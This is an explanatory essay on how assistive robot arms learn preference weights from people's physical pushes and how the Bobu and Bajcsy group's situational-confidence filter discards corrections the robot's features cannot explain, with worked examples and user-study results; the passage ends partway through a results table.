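# When a robot discards human corrections it cannot explain

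## How a robot learns from being pushed

A robot arm is carrying a cup to a table beside the person it serves. It passes too close to her, and she pushes it away from her body. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) uses this case to show how a robot can misinterpret a push. The robot's software measures the cup's distance from the table but not its distance from a person. Her push also happens to lower the cup a little. The robot registers only that change, interprets the push as a request to lower the cup, and moves closer to the table, which she never asked for.

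In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) suggest one remedy for assistive robots. The robot discards a push when none of the preferences it can represent would explain it, and carries on with the task. That remedy and the case against it are the subject here.

A correction is a person's intervention, usually a push on the robot's arm, that changes what the robot is doing during a task. Most robots that work near people do not learn from corrections. Under impedance control, the most common scheme, the arm behaves like a spring and damper centred on its planned path, so it gives way when pushed and returns to the path when released. Someone who wants her mug carried lower has to hold the arm down for the whole trip. In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*,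 Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017) argued that this wastes information. People mostly push a robot because it is doing something wrong, so a push is evidence about what they want. The later proposal to discard corrections was meant to fix the method they built on this idea.

### Features, weights and costs

To learn from a push, the robot first needs a way to represent preferences. It starts with features, which are measurable aspects of behaviour that a preference can depend on, such as the cup's distance from the table. Bobu and colleagues used three in their 2020 examples: the squared speed of the motion, the distance to the table, and how far the cup intrudes into a zone around a laptop. The robot measures each feature at every time step along a path and adds up the values to get one total per feature. For example, a path that stays high above the table for a long time has a large total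 for distance to the table.

The preference weights, written θ, are numbers saying how much each feature matters. Multiply each total by its weight, add the products, and the sum is the cost of the path:

cost = θ₁Φ₁ + θ₂Φ₂ + …

where Φ₁ is the total for the first feature, and so on. The robot plans by searching for the path with the lowest cost. A positive weight on table distance makes height expensive, so the cup travels low; at zero the robot is indifferent to height, and a negative weight would send the cup upwards. (The 2017 paper mostly writes the same thing as a reward to maximise, which flips the signs.)

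The robot's hypothesis space is the set of all preferences it can represent, which here means every setting of the weights on its features. Even with one feature, this space contains infinitely many preferences, but it can still be too narrow. No weight on distance from the table can express a wish that the robot keep away from someone's body. When the hypothesis space does not contain what the person actually wants, it is misspecified. The obvious cause is that the designer forgot a feature. *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations* (2023) adds another, in which the robot has the feature but its training does not carry over to the room it is now in. Bobu and colleagues point out that the problem is not limited to hand-written features, since any model will eventually fail to capture the motive behind some human action.

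The robot also needs an assumption that connects pushes to preferences. The usual choice is the noisily rational model, in which a person is more likely to choose an action the better it serves their preferences. The probability of a push is proportional to exp(−β × cost), where the cost includes both the path that results from the push and the effort of pushing, since people prefer to avoid effort. β sets how closely actions follow preferences. Suppose one push has a cost of 2 and another has a cost of 4. With β = 1, the first is about 7.4 times as likely as the second. With β = 0.1, it is only about 1.2 times as likely. With β = 0, all pushes are equally likely, so the robot can't learn anything from a push about what the person wants. The 2017 method holds β fixed, whereas the proposal to discard corrections first estimates β and uses it as a measure of "situational confidence".

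In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025), 60 participants supervised a robot at pick-and-place tasks. The paper lists three assumptions behind earlier work on learning from corrections: people intervene only when the robot's objective differs significantly from their own, they can accurately predict whether a correction is necessary, and they trade precision against physical effort. These assumptions are generous to people, and all three are easy to doubt when a person has just noticed a metal arm near her face.

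### From a push to a new weight

Bajcsy and colleagues model the problem as a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard model for acting when part of the situation is hidden. Here the hidden part is the true weights, and the robot would keep a probability for every possible setting of them and revise those probabilities after each push. The exact calculation is far too slow for an arm that must respond while a hand is still on it, so their robot instead keeps a single best guess at the weights and reasons about whole paths rather than momentary forces.

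The robot senses a force at one instant. What it needs is a guess at the entire path that the person would have liked. So it bends its planned path at the point where she pushed and spreads the bend smoothly to the neighbouring points, leaving the start and the end where they were. Bajcsy and colleagues compute the bend as

new path = old path + μA⁻¹U

where U is the push at the moment of contact and zero at every other moment, μ sets the size of the bend, and the matrix A determines how the bend spreads. Without the spreading, a single point of the path would jump sideways and the rest would stay as it was. The deformation technique itself comes from Losey and O'Malley (2017), in *Trajectory Deformations from Physical Human-Robot Interaction*.

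The robot then adds up its features along both paths and compares the totals. If the bent path has a lower total for some feature, the robot concludes that the person wants less of that feature and raises its weight; if the total is higher, it lowers the weight. This is the unfiltered update rule:

θ′ = θ − α(Φ_new − Φ_old)

Here θ′ is the new set of weights, Φ_new and Φ_old are the feature totals of the bent and the original path, and α is a small positive number that sets how far one push can move the weights. The rule comes out of a short optimisation. The robot looks for weights under which the bent path is as much cheaper than the old one as possible, and pays a penalty for straying from its current guess. That means choosing θ′ to minimise

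θ′ · (Φ_new − Φ_old) + ‖θ′ − θ‖² / 2α

and setting the derivative to zero gives the rule above. Afterwards the robot plans a fresh path with the new weights and follows it, compliantly, until it senses another push.

The derivation assumes that the bent path is an improvement by the robot's own measures, so it excludes the possibility that the push was about something else. Bobu and colleagues show that the rule is a special case of a more general one, with the probability of an irrelevant correction set to zero. The term for human effort also drops out of the derivation, because it does not depend on the weights. So although the robot's model of people includes a dislike of wasted effort, the update does not take into account whether the push was a sensible way to get its result.

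Now take the woman and her cup, with invented numbers. Let α be 0.1, and let the robot's weight on table distance be 0.2. She pushes the arm sideways, away from her body, and because arms with many joints are awkward to push in exactly one direction, the bent path also comes out lower, with a summed table distance 3 less than before. The new weight is

0.2 − 0.1 × (−3) = 0.5

The robot now gives table distance two and a half times its previous weight and replans, though she never thought about the table. If her hand had slipped upwards instead, raising the total by 3, the weight would have gone to −0.1 and the robot would have started to prefer height. So what the robot learns depends on an accidental movement during the push, and the calculation does not include what she meant by it. This is unintended learning, a change in the robot's learned preferences that the person did not mean to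 cause.

There are good reasons for the robot to learn weights, even though it would do less harm if it only kept the bent path. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) compared the two approaches in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, a longer account of this line of work, using a simulated person who did not want coffee carried over a laptop. The robot that learned weights followed the preferred path unaided after four corrections, while the robot that only bent its path needed more. Learned weights, including mistaken ones, also carry over to new situations, so a robot that has learned to stay close to one table will stay close to the next.

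### Two studies of learning from pushes

Bajcsy and colleagues tested the rule on a seven-jointed JACO2 arm with ten people from the Berkeley community, all with technical backgrounds. Each person worked with a robot that learned from pushes and with one under plain impedance control. The three tasks were to keep a cup upright, keep it low over the table, and keep it away from a laptop. Each person attempted each task twice with each robot, which always began with the wrong objective. Because the experimenters could not observe participants' private preferences, they chose the correct behaviour themselves, showed it to participants beforehand, and asked them to get the robot to do it with as little intervention as possible.

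The learning robot did better on every objective measure. People used less force and spent less time in contact with the arm, and the robot ended up closer to the desired behaviour (p < 0.0001 for each). On seven-point scales, participants rated its understanding of what they wanted at 5.10, against 1.70 for impedance control, and its collaboration at 4.80, against 1.80. They did not find it easier to anticipate (4.70 against 4.90). One participant said that with a hard enough push the robot "would seem to fall into another mode".

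The sample is small, and the baseline was designed not to learn, so some gap was expected. The study does show that ordinary pushes contain enough information to correct a wrong weight mid-task, but the conditions were favorable. In each task the robot had two features, speed and the one that needed correcting. Even in the warm-up exercise, where people pushed the arm away from their bodies, much like the woman with the cup, the robot could represent what they meant.

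When a push can change two or more features, unintended learning occurs even if the robot is missing no relevant feature. In the invented example, suppose the robot also has a feature for the cup's intrusion into a zone around the woman's body, with a starting weight of zero. Her push lowers the body total by 6 and the table total by 3. The unfiltered rule correctly raises the body weight to 0.6, but it also wrongly raises the table weight to 0.5.

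The same four researchers addressed this problem in 2018, in *Learning from Physical Human Corrections, One Feature at a Time*. They assume that a person means to change only one feature at any given moment. The robot scales the features so that their changes are comparable, finds the one whose total changed most, and updates only that feature's weight. In the example, it would pick the body feature and keep the table weight at 0.2. The person can still correct something else a moment later.

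Losey and colleagues tested this idea in a simulation and a user study. The simulated person wanted the cup lower but tended to tug it towards herself by mistake. She had to make corrections during an average of 5.24 time steps with the robot that updated everything at once, and 3.56 with the robot that updated one thing at a time. With a simulated person who pushed perfectly, the two robots behaved identically.

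The user study had twelve participants and a robot that weighed three features: path length, distance from the table and the cup's orientation. Only the table weight was wrong in one task, while both the table and orientation weights were wrong in the other. On both tasks, learning one weight at a time produced significantly fewer updates in the wrong direction than updating them all together, and participants felt less need to undo what the robot had wrongly learned. When both weights were wrong, one-at-a-time learning also ended closer to the true preferences. When only the table weight was wrong, it protected the already correct orientation weight but learned the table weight significantly less well. How long and how hard people pushed did not differ significantly between the methods. The ratings need some caution because participants knew which method they were working with and how it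 worked.

The experimenters had also told participants which aspects of the task the robot was aware of, so they had little reason to correct anything else. Choosing the feature that changed most helps only if the right feature is among the candidates. Without the body feature, the one-at-a-time rule attributes the woman's push to table distance, the only feature available, and the weight goes to 0.5 as before.

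Bobu and colleagues found that real pushes behave like the invented one. They recorded people correcting an arm that was holding a cup, and pushes aimed at a feature outside the robot's hypothesis space still shifted the features inside it by amounts too large to ignore. In an example from their 2020 paper, a person repeatedly corrects the arm to keep a mug upright, but the robot can represent only distance from the table. Under the unfiltered rule, the robot keeps changing the table weight in response to pushes that have nothing to do with the table, and the arm's path oscillates.

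## What makes a correction unexplained

The woman's push lowered the cup a little, but she pushed mostly sideways. If she had wanted the cup lower, pushing straight down would have lowered it more with less effort. A robot can detect this mismatch even without a model of the human body.

A correction is unexplained when it is a poor way of achieving anything the robot can represent, compared with the other pushes the person could have made. Bobu and colleagues argue that there is a better push for each possible setting of the weights, so no setting explains the one the person gave. Almost every human push falls a little short of the ideal, though, so the robot needs to measure how far short this one falls.

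### Which hypothesis, and whether any

A robot that learns by Bayes' rule starts with a probability for each hypothesis. It multiplies each one by the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed push if that hypothesis were true, and then divides by the total so that the probabilities add up to one. This division loses useful information because it keeps only the ratio between the likelihoods, not their size. If the push had a probability of 5% under one hypothesis and 0.7% under the other, the robot would end up with the same beliefs as if the figures had been 50% and 7%. The robot can therefore become nearly certain of a hypothesis that explains the push badly if the others explain it even worse.

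Tracking uncertainty doesn't fix this. Bobu and colleagues point out that even methods that maintain a full probability distribution use human input only as evidence about which hypothesis is correct, never to test whether *any* of them is.

Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, explain that a Bayesian learner can never come to believe a hypothesis outside the set it started with. If the truth lies outside that set, more data will concentrate belief on the hypotheses that give the data the highest likelihood, which may or may not be close to the truth in the respects that matter. If several hypotheses fit equally well, belief can alternate between them forever. For a robot with no feature for the person's body, the best approximation to "keep away from me" is some claim about the table, and further pushes may only make the robot surer of it.

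Gelman and Shalizi's remedy is to check the model outside the updating, by simulating data from the fitted model and seeing whether the real data look similar. A robot arm in someone's kitchen has no statistician to do this, so it needs a check it can run on its own.

### Confidence as a second unknown

The check that Bobu and colleagues use comes from work on predicting where people will walk. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) studied a small quadcopter that must cross a room where a person is walking. The quadcopter predicts her path with the noisily rational model, assuming that she is heading for some goal by the most direct route.

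Researchers usually read β in this model as how rational the person is, but Fisac and colleagues read it as the robot's confidence in its own model. Someone who steps around spilled coffee looks irrational to a robot whose model leaves out the coffee, though she is behaving sensibly and the model has failed. Their robot therefore keeps a probability for each of about ten values of β and revises these probabilities as it watches her move. It also gives older observations less weight, because a model that fits her now may not fit her a few seconds later.

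The researchers recorded 48 walks by 16 people and had a simulated quadcopter fly among the recorded walkers, with β either inferred, fixed at 0.05 or fixed at 10. When the floor was clear and the robot knew the person's goal, the three versions did about equally well. When people walked around a spill that the robot did not know about, the version that inferred β almost always kept a safe distance, while both fixed versions came closer to the person. The inferring version also reached its destination sooner. When people walked to a goal missing from the robot's list, all three versions kept similar distances, but the inferring version arrived several seconds sooner. Recorded walkers can't react to a quadcopter, so this is a limited test of sharing a room, but it supports the claim that apparent irrationality can reveal a gap in the robot's model while there is still time to respond.

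Bobu and colleagues took the idea from predicting a person to learning from her, and called β situational confidence. Their robot holds a joint belief, b(θ, β), which gives a probability to every combination of weights and confidence. After an input u, the new belief is

b′(θ, β) ∝ P(u | θ, β) × b(θ, β)

where P(u | θ, β) is the probability of the input under the noisily rational model, and the robot rescales the results to add up to one. The robot flags the input as unexplained if, for every θ,

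the β with the highest b′(β | θ) is less than ε

Here b′(β | θ) is the robot's belief about β assuming θ is what the person wants, and ε is a threshold that the designer sets. The robot raises a flag if, under every preference it considers, the person would have to be acting more or less at random.

How the robot should respond to an unexplained correction is a separate decision. Bobu and colleagues suggest that it stop and ask for clarification in collaborative work, such as carrying an object together, but that assistive robots discard the input. *Detecting Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Robot Learning from Human Input* (Bobu, 2020) describes the assistive setting as one in which the robot carries out a known task and accommodates preferences where possible. If that description is right, a robot that discards a push ignores a preference but still does the task. It isn't obvious that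 a push away from someone's body fits the description.

The quadcopter and the assistive arm estimate confidence in the same way but behave differently when it falls. The quadcopter's predictions spread out, so it gives the walker more room, while the arm responds less to the person's corrections.

### The calculation in miniature

An invented example shows what the second unknown does. A person can choose among three motions, each with a cost for height above the table and a cost for closeness to a laptop:

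- a = (0, 1), which stays low but passes over the laptop
- b = (1, 0), which avoids the laptop but travels high
- c = (1, 0.6), which travels high and also passes fairly near the laptop

The robot has two hypotheses, "only the table matters" and "only the laptop matters", and begins with 50% on each. The person chooses motion c. Perhaps c keeps the cup away from her body, but the robot has no feature for that. By the features it does have, a is better for the table, b is better for the laptop, and no mixture of the two concerns would make c the best of the three.

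Now compare a robot that fixes β at 5 with one that also considers β = 0.1, giving the two values equal probability at the start. The noisily rational model gives these chances of choosing c:

| If the person cares about | β = 5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| only the table | 0.7% | 32.2% |
| only the laptop | 4.7% | 33.1% |

The robot with fixed β uses only the middle column. Both numbers there are tiny, but one is about seven times the other, so the robot becomes 88% sure that she cares about the laptop. If she chooses c again, it becomes 98% sure.

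The robot that infers β uses all four numbers. The two in the right-hand column are much larger, so the robot puts 92% of its belief on β = 0.1. They are also nearly equal, so it learns almost nothing about her preferences and ends at 53% for the laptop. The robot also raises the flag, because β = 0.1 is the more likely value whether it assumes she cares about the table (98%) or the laptop (88%).

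The robot nearly ignored her choice even without a threshold. The closer its belief about β moves to zero, the less the robot learns. The threshold turns this gradual effect into a yes-or-no decision.

Caution slows the robot's learning when she chooses a, which is exactly what someone who cares only about the table would do. The robot with fixed β becomes 99% sure that she cares only about the table. The robot that infers β reaches only 81%, because it still assigns a 40% probability to her choosing almost at random. A second a raises the 81% to 92%, and a third raises it to 97%.

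In effect, the low value of β is a "none of the above" option. Gelman and Shalizi warn that adding such an option to a Bayesian model would substantially change its conclusions, even if one could work out how likely the data are under that option. It does so here. The robot implements the option simply by treating a person whose motive it can't represent as acting at random. This assumption is false, since someone protecting her body acts with a clear purpose, but it stops the robot from wrongly attributing to her a purpose it can represent.

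Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how often people want something the robot can't represent. There is some general support for accepting it. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports, from theory and experiments, that overestimating β is particularly harmful when a system learns what people want, and that inferring β helps by avoiding this error.

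### Why the weights need a fixed length

β multiplies a cost that is a weighted sum, so β and the overall size of the weights appear only as a product. If the robot doubles every weight and halves β, every motion keeps the same probability.

Without a fix, this would make the threshold meaningless. In the example, weights of (1, 0) with β = 5 give the same predictions as weights of (50, 0) with β = 0.1. The robot could describe the same careful person as highly consistent with moderate preferences or as almost random with very strong ones. Nothing she did could show which description was right.

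Bobu and colleagues therefore allow only weight vectors of length one, meaning the squares of the weights add up to one. The two hypotheses above already satisfy this. A third, "the table and the laptop matter equally", is written as about (0.71, 0.71) instead of (1, 1). With the length fixed, θ represents only how the person trades one feature against another, and β measures how closely her behaviour follows that trade-off. The robot can then compare β across hypotheses.

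The robot can't treat β as an absolute score, because β depends on the units in which features are measured. If the distance to the table is measured in centimetres instead of metres, the table cost becomes a hundred times larger, and the β that fits the same behaviour becomes a hundred times smaller. No single value of ε will therefore suit every robot. Bobu and colleagues suggest calibrating ε for the task with a few simulated motions, including some that the robot's features explain and some that they don't.

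### Inputs that only look unexplained

An unexplained input is unexpected and leaves the robot uncertain about what the person wants. Other inputs can also be unexpected or leave the robot uncertain, and still be worth learning from.

Some inputs fit several hypotheses well. A fourth motion in the example, d = (0, 0), would stay low and also avoid the laptop. If the person chooses d, the robot is split 50–50 between the table and the laptop, as undecided as it was after c. But d is an excellent choice under either hypothesis, and the robot puts 65% of its belief in the high β. More input would help here, since the next motion may separate the two hypotheses. Choosing c again does not help, because belief in the low β rises to 99% while belief in the laptop stays near 50%. A robot that considered only its uncertainty about θ would confuse the two situations.

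A well-aimed input can also be noisy. Bobu and colleagues illustrate this with three demonstrations in which the arm moves a cup from a shelf to a table and the robot infers the objective from the whole motion. In the first, a computer-generated motion kept the cup as close to the table as possible, and the robot put most of its belief on the correct weights and the highest available β. In the second, a person tried to do the same thing, and the robot still found the correct weights, but with a lower β and less certainty. In the third, a computer-generated motion kept the cup away from the person's body, which the robot had no feature for. The robot's belief spread almost evenly over all the weights, at the lowest values of β. A low β therefore does not show that the person was clumsy, because this motion was perfect for its purpose and still got a lower β than the human's imperfect one.

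But the line between noise and an unknown motive is a matter of degree. Suppose the person in the example aims for a, but her hand slips and the table cost is 0.2 instead of 0. If the robot adds this sloppy motion to the original three options, it still slightly favours the high β under the table hypothesis, so it doesn't raise the flag. If the slip raises the table cost to 0.3, the robot favours the low β under both hypotheses and flags a motion that was meant for the table. A robot with more than two values of β could describe moderate sloppiness better, but the designer would still have to decide how much to tolerate.

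A correction can contradict what the robot believes and still have an explanation, though the two cases are easy to confuse. Suppose the robot is already 99% sure that only the table matters, with its belief about β still evenly split, and the person chooses b. This contradicts the robot's belief about what she cares about, but it is what someone who cares about the laptop would do. The robot should not flag the choice as unexplained, and under Bobu and colleagues' condition it doesn't. If only the table matters, β = 0.1 is far more likely, but if she cares about the laptop, β = 5 has 73% of the belief, and one such hypothesis is enough for the correction to count as explained.

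This is why the robot has to check β separately for every θ. Its overall belief about β puts 95% probability on the low value, because the table hypothesis still dominates, so a robot that checked only that belief would dismiss a clear correction. Fisac and colleagues describe a shortcut with the same weakness, in which the robot estimates β only for its current best guess at θ. That suits a quadcopter, which mainly needs to know whether its current predictions are reliable. An arm using the shortcut would tend to dismiss the corrections that show its current guess is wrong. Some filters do reject input because it contradicts the current estimate, but that is a different policy with different risks.

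The gradual version of the method still has part of this problem. After b, the robot's belief in the laptop rises from 1% to only about 4%, whereas it would rise to 59% if β were fixed at 5. A confident robot that can attribute corrections to randomness will discount a good deal of contrary evidence before it changes its estimate, even when it has not flagged anything.

Statisticians make the same distinction between a model that fails and a prior belief that was mistaken. Evans (2007), in *Comment*, separates data that would be surprising under every distribution in a model from data that are surprising only under the distributions the analyst had favoured. He adds that the model should be checked first, because a conflict with prior belief only makes sense if some part of the model fits. The practical reason, according to *Using prior expansions for prior-data conflict checking* (2019),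 is that no choice of prior can fix inferences from a poor model. The robot should respond to b by shifting its belief to another hypothesis, but after c its hypothesis space contains none worth shifting to.

### Two demonstrations with real people

Bobu and colleagues tested the joint belief on demonstrations by 12 people. Each person practised moving a JACO arm by hand, then guided it from the upper shelf of a cupboard, across a laptop, to just above a table while it held a cup of coffee. They analysed the demonstrations afterwards, so the robot did not have to respond in real time. The analysis used the same three features as before.

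The noisily rational model compares each motion with every other motion the person could have made, which the researchers could not calculate exactly. They instead used 1,500 motions, generated by optimising for random weights on the robot's features. They considered 19 unit-length weight vectors with no negative weights, and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100. They acknowledge that their way of choosing the comparison motions has no theoretical justification, though it worked well in practice.

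In one task, the experimenters asked people to keep the coffee away from the laptop, a preference the robot could represent. Ten of the 12 demonstrations gave high confidence in the correct weights, but the other two came too close to the laptop. When the researchers combined all 12, the robot's confidence that the laptop was what mattered rose, but the most likely β was about 1, compared with 100 for one of the good demonstrations alone. This is reasonable, since the full set was less consistent than the best demonstrations in it. A threshold that suits single demonstrations may therefore be too strict for a pooled set.

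In the other task, the experimenters asked people to keep the robot's hand away from their bodies so that it wouldn't spill coffee on their clothes. The robot again had no feature for this preference, which is close to what the woman with the cup wanted. For the one demonstration the researchers plotted, the robot's belief spread across all the weights at low values of β. Combining all 12 demonstrations moved even more belief to the lowest values. A robot with a fixed β would have had to divide its belief among preferences that nobody held.

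These results are encouraging, but the test was fairly easy. A demonstration shows the robot a whole motion, while a correction is one push at one moment, so the robot needs a faster way to estimate β while the person is still pushing. The experimenters also knew what each person was trying to do and picked tasks that fell clearly inside or outside the robot's features. Bobu's short summary says that poorly explained demonstrations always led to low β, however many there were, but the longer paper reports an exception. When people started from a different position and demonstrated keeping the robot away from their bodies, some of their motions also happened to avoid the laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that those motions were about the laptop.

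## How the filter works and what its tests found

Updating a full joint belief over weights and confidence would take too long during a push, even with only a few features. In the online method of Bobu and colleagues, the robot therefore estimates β first, without guessing what the person wants, and then uses the estimate to decide how far to move the weights.

The split depends on the assumption that a person first decides what feature totals she wants the path to have, then picks a push that will produce them with little effort. Pushes that would produce the same totals serve her preferences equally well, whatever the weights θ are. The robot can therefore judge a push by how much effort it wasted, without knowing θ.

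This test is narrower than the condition in the previous section, where the robot checked β under every preference it could represent. The online method checks only whether the push was an efficient way to produce certain feature totals, not whether anyone would want those totals.

### Measuring wasted effort

When the robot senses a push u, it bends its planned path as before and adds up the features along the bent path to get Φ_new. It then searches for the smallest push, u*, that would have produced the same totals:

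minimise ‖u*‖² subject to Φ(old path + μA⁻¹U*) = Φ_new

Here U* is u* at the moment of contact and zero at every other moment. The squared size of a push, ‖u‖², is the sum of the squared torques (turning forces) on the arm's joints, and serves as a measure of the person's effort. If the robot measures only the distance from the table, and the push lowered the cup, u* will be roughly a push straight down. Bobu and colleagues run this search with off-the-shelf optimisation software, which can return a poor answer from a bad starting point, but they got reasonable results by starting from a push of zero.

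The robot's estimate of β, written β̂, depends on the gap between the two pushes:

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

k is the number of dimensions a push has, which is seven for an arm with seven joints, and λ is the weight that the model of the person gives to effort. The 2018 paper leaves λ out, which amounts to setting it to 1.

The formula comes from asking which value of β makes the observed push most probable. Under the noisily rational model, pushes cluster around the most efficient one, and the cluster tightens as β grows. Bobu and colleagues approximate the cluster with a bell curve centred on u*. The logarithm of the push's probability is then

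(k/2) log β − βλ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²) + a constant

The first term grows with β, because a tight cluster makes the pushes near its centre more probable. The second term subtracts a penalty for wasted effort, which also grows with β. Setting the derivative to zero gives the formula above, which is the value of β at which the two balance. If a push wastes no effort, its β̂ is infinite.

In an invented example, k = 7 and λ = 1. Someone who wants the cup lower pushes mostly downwards, with a squared size of 10. The smallest push that would have lowered the cup as much has a squared size of 9, so β̂ is 7 / (2 × 1) = 3.5. The woman from the first example pushes just as hard, but mostly sideways. A push straight down with a squared size of 2 would have lowered the cup as much as hers did, so β̂ is 7 / (2 × 8), or about 0.44. The robot is one eighth as confident that she was trying to lower the cup.

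The formula uses the difference in effort, not the ratio, so it rates a hard push as less well explained than a gentle one in the same direction. If the first person pushes twice as hard and the feature totals change in proportion, both squared sizes quadruple, to 40 and 36, and β̂ drops from 3.5 to about 0.9, although the aim was just as good. This follows from the algebra, and nobody seems to have measured how much it matters. It could matter a good deal close to someone's body, since a person startled by a robot arm will probably shove it.

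People often change more than one feature by accident, so Bobu and colleagues have the robot calculate β̂ separately for each feature. The computation grows only in proportion to the number of features. Suppose the robot did have a feature for distance from the woman's body, and her push had a squared size of 10, with 8 from the sideways part and 2 from the downward part. For the body feature, β̂ is 7 / (2 × 2) = 1.75, and for the table feature it is still 0.44. The robot can learn about her body and mostly ignore the table. Unlike the one-at-a-time rule, which always picks a feature, the filter can also reject all of them.

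### Shrinking the update

The robot still has to decide whether 0.44 is low. Bobu and colleagues introduce a variable E, which is 1 if some setting of the weights explains the correction and 0 if none does. (In 2018 they called it "relevance" and wrote it r.) The robot cannot observe E, but it has two curves, fitted in advance, that show how common each value of β̂ is among explained and among unexplained pushes. It uses Bayes' rule to calculate from these curves the probability that a push is explained. If a β̂ of 0.44 is four times as common among unexplained pushes, and the two kinds were equally likely beforehand, that probability is 20%.

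Bobu and colleagues start from even odds, which assumes that half of all pushes concern something the robot cannot represent. If nine pushes in ten concerned features that the robot has, the same evidence would leave a 69% probability that those features explain this push.

The robot then updates its weights with a modified form of the unfiltered rule:

θ′ = θ − αw(Φ_new − Φ_old)

The only addition is the factor w, which lies between 0 and 1. At 1 the robot learns from the push in full, and at 0 it keeps its old weights. In the example of the woman and her cup, the unfiltered rule raised the weight on table distance from 0.2 to 0.5. If w is 0.1, the new weight is

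0.2 − 0.1 × 0.1 × (−3) = 0.23

It would be natural to use the probability that the push is explained as w, but the method also takes into account how the push changed the features:

w = Γ₁ / (Γ₁ + Γ₀)

For a single feature whose total changed by Δ, the two terms are

Γ₁ = P(E = 1 | β̂) × exp(−θ′Δ)

Γ₀ = P(E = 0 | β̂) × √(ν/π) × exp(−νΔ²)

Γ₁ measures how well the change fits an attempt to lower the cost of the path, and Γ₀ measures how well it fits random scatter around the planned path. The designer uses ν to set how tight that scatter is. The new weight θ′ appears on both sides of the update, so the robot must solve for it numerically.

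This makes a large accidental change harder for the robot to dismiss as scatter than a small one. It also gives more credit to a change in the direction the robot already favours than to a change the other way. If the table weight stayed at 0.2, Γ₁ would be multiplied by about 1.8 for a push that lowered the total by 3, and by about 0.55 for a push that raised it by 3.

After the update, the robot plans a new path. Ideally it would repeat the whole cycle 60 times a second, but path planning is too slow, so once the robot has registered a push, it ignores further forces until the new path is ready. According to Bobu and colleagues, when the robot does learn, the person feels the arm change course under her hand and stops pushing. When the filter has suppressed the update, she feels no such change. If she keeps pushing, the robot treats the next reading as another correction.

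The filter affects only what the robot learns. The arm is still under impedance control, so it stays as far away as she wanted only while she holds it there.

### Setting it up

Fitting the two curves requires collecting pushes and labeling each one as explained or unexplained. Bobu and colleagues could label theirs because they had told people what to correct. For each feature, they fitted a chi-squared distribution, a lopsided curve over positive numbers, to each kind of push.

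With these curves, the choice of λ does not affect the comparison, because changing λ rescales every β̂, including those in the labelled data.

The scatter setting ν needs more care, because the filter stops working if ν is either too high or too low. Take an invented push that changed a feature total by 0.1, and suppose that β̂ gives it only a 10% probability of being explained. With the weight close to zero, the factor w comes out as follows:

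| ν | w |
|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.95 |
| 50 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 |

Γ₀ shrinks to almost nothing when ν is either tiny or huge. A tiny ν spreads the model's distribution of random changes so widely that any particular change is improbable, while a huge ν concentrates it so close to zero that a change of 0.1 is very improbable. In both cases, the robot learns in full from a push even though it assigns a 90% probability to the push being unexplained.

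A good value of ν depends on the units of the features, and for some units no good value exists. The woman's push changed the table total by 3. If β̂ implied a 10% probability that the push was explained, even the best ν would leave w at about 0.84, and the table weight would rise to 0.45. That probability would have to be below 0.5% to bring w down to the 0.1 used above. So the designer has to scale the features sensibly as well as choose ν.

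Bobu and colleagues recommend checking the settings against the labelled pushes. The unexplained pushes should barely move the weights, and the explained ones should move them by a suitable amount. They say they cannot yet automate this, and that without it the settings can have "profound effects" on how well the method works. Later work also relies on settings chosen in advance. In *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues concede that somebody has to tune the threshold between a small β̂ and a large one beforehand. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) also compares β̂ with a preset threshold to decide when a person should teach the robot a new feature.

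### One push at a time

The labelled pushes came from an experiment in which the robot did not learn. Twelve people, none of whom had taken part in the demonstration study, each worked with a JACO arm that carried a cup along a fixed path. The researchers asked them to correct the cup's distance from the table, its distance from the person, or its angle, and to push only once during the motion.

Afterwards the researchers calculated what β̂ would have been if the robot had been given different subsets of these features, so they could use the same push in both conditions. A push to straighten the cup counts as explained if the robot has a feature for the cup's angle, and as unexplained if it has only the distance to the table. Differences in people's strength or skill therefore cannot account for the result.

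β̂ was significantly higher for explained pushes (F(1,521) = 9.91, p = 0.0017). Unexplained pushes gave values close to zero, while explained ones had a higher average and covered a wider range, which Bobu and colleagues put down to differences in how well people pushed.

This is good evidence that β̂ carries information about whether the robot has the right feature, but weaker evidence that β̂ can sort individual pushes, as the filter must. The analysis included over 500 values from only 12 people, so even a modest average difference could reach significance. By the usual conversion, an F of 9.91 with 521 degrees of freedom means that the explained/unexplained distinction accounts for about 2% of the relevant variation in β̂. Bobu and colleagues report no error rate for individual pushes. The wide range among explained pushes also suggests that low values will be less reliable than high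 ones. A high β̂ is a strong sign that the robot has the right feature, but a low one could come from a missing feature or from someone pushing clumsily at a feature the robot has.

### Learning while people push

The second experiment tested the whole method, with the robot updating its weights as people pushed. The 2018 and 2020 papers both report this experiment and the single-push experiment, with the same statistics, so they are one body of evidence.

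Twelve people from the campus community took part, six women and six men aged 18 to 30. Ten had technical backgrounds, and none had used the robot before. In every task, the robot took a cup from the participant and put it on the table. It carried the cup too high in two tasks and held it at the wrong angle in the other two. For each fault, the robot had the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in the other. Everyone did all four tasks with both the filtered and the unfiltered rule, in random order and without being told how either rule worked.

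As in the earlier study of learning from pushes, the researchers decided what the right behaviour was. They showed each participant the faulty path and then the desired one. Each participant had a practice round and then two recorded rounds. In the tasks where the robot lacked the feature, the researchers also told participants to correct any other unwanted changes in the robot's path.

The tests used two measures. The first, regret, was the difference between the feature totals of the path the robot took and those of the desired path. The second was the total distance the weights moved during learning, which is greater when they swing back and forth than when they move steadily to a value.

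| Filtered compared with unfiltered | Robot has the feature | Robot lacks the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | no significant difference (p = 0.9991) | lower (p = 0.001) |
| Distance travelled by the weights | no significant difference (p = 0.1584) | lower (p = 0.0025) |

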